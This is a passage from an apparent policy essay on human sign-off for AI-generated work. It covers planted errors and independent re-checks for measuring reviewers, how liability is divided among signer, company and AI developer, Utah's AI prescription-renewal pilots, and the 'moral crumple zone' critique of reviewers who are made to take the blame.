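A company can identify its careful reviewers by having a second person re-check some of the signed items without seeing the first reviewer's decision, or by planting errors. Counting approvals doesn't work, because careful and careless reviewers both approve good work. If Larkfield puts 20 wrong entries in a reviewer's queue and she flags ten, it can roughly estimate what share of defects she recognizes, and so whether it needs 149 entries or 299. Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when real ones are rare.

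Somebody has to remove every planted error before it reaches the accounts, and employees may resent the trick. Re-checking costs money, and if it works well, the signature may add little. In one experiment, signing had no benefit when an audit was possible. The signature still identifies the person to ask when the re-check finds a problem.

The second check should be able to catch what the first one missed. Larkfield can easily rerun an agent, but the same model may make the same mistake twice. The separately written checkers for the Riemann proof are a better example, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. Utah says that outside auditing firms and academic organizations review the pilots' decision logs, and that the state itself verifies the companies' main figures. Checks from outside the companies matter because the companies employ the physicians whose names appear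 on the renewals.

### Who should be liable

If the signer is liable, the person with the work in front of her has a strong reason to check it. But she may not be able to pay for a large loss, and if her liability depends on what she knew, she can reduce it by not checking the work.

The company can pay a penalty, and it decides how many items each reviewer gets and what happens when one refuses to sign. However, shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate penalty, and the managers who set the workload may not be affected.

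The AI's developer may be the only party that can fix an error for every customer at once, and it usually has the most test results. But it can't see how each customer uses the model, and a customer who expects the developer to pay for mistakes has less reason to look for them.

Each party could be liable for what it controls. The signer would be liable for false statements about her own checks, the company for harm to others and for the working conditions it sets, and the developer for what it told customers about the model's reliability. Courts would still have to decide hard cases, such as who is liable for an error that no reasonable check would have caught.

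Utah places most of the responsibility on the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. The state also requires companies in its pilots to insure against such harm or cover it themselves. Nolla runs both the AI system and the prescribing service, so patients don't have to work out which of two companies to sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, called Doctronic's accountability for injuries under its earlier agreement with the state murky. The state has since listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to that pilot.

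### The signer as scapegoat

Critics of human sign-off worry that the signer will take the blame for a system she can't control. Farrag and Saber cite Elish, who calls this a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Farrag and Saber find the same structure in the documentation of coding agents.

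The objection is convincing when a reviewer has 36 seconds per entry and must certify that every entry is accurate. If something goes wrong, Larkfield can produce her signature, blame her and dismiss her, but requiring the signature would not have led to any more checking.

Removing her name might not help. Farrag and Saber also cite Romanchuk and Bondar, who describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which an organization makes a decision that nobody in it has both the authority to make and the capacity to understand. Without a named reviewer, Larkfield might have no one whose job is to stop a bad entry.

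A better answer is to give the signer real control. The EU's AI Act will require organizations to assign oversight of high-risk AI systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Reviewers also need enough time, and the manager who sets their workload could certify that they had it. At Larkfield, the manager would certify that the reviewer had ten minutes for each entry she signed and that anyone who overruled her refusal to sign gave a written reason. A Wells Fargo manager who expected a hundred affidavits back in half an hour could not have honestly signed such a statement.

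Utah's pilots show how hard it is to avoid the problem entirely. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's license, including those in Nolla's third stage that no physician reads, because the state wants patients always to have an accountable practitioner. It says a physician approves each renewal, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. A physician can honestly certify that she has examined such a protocol and would stop the system if the monthly sample turned up bad prescriptions. But her name on a prescription she never saw is a ritual sign-off.
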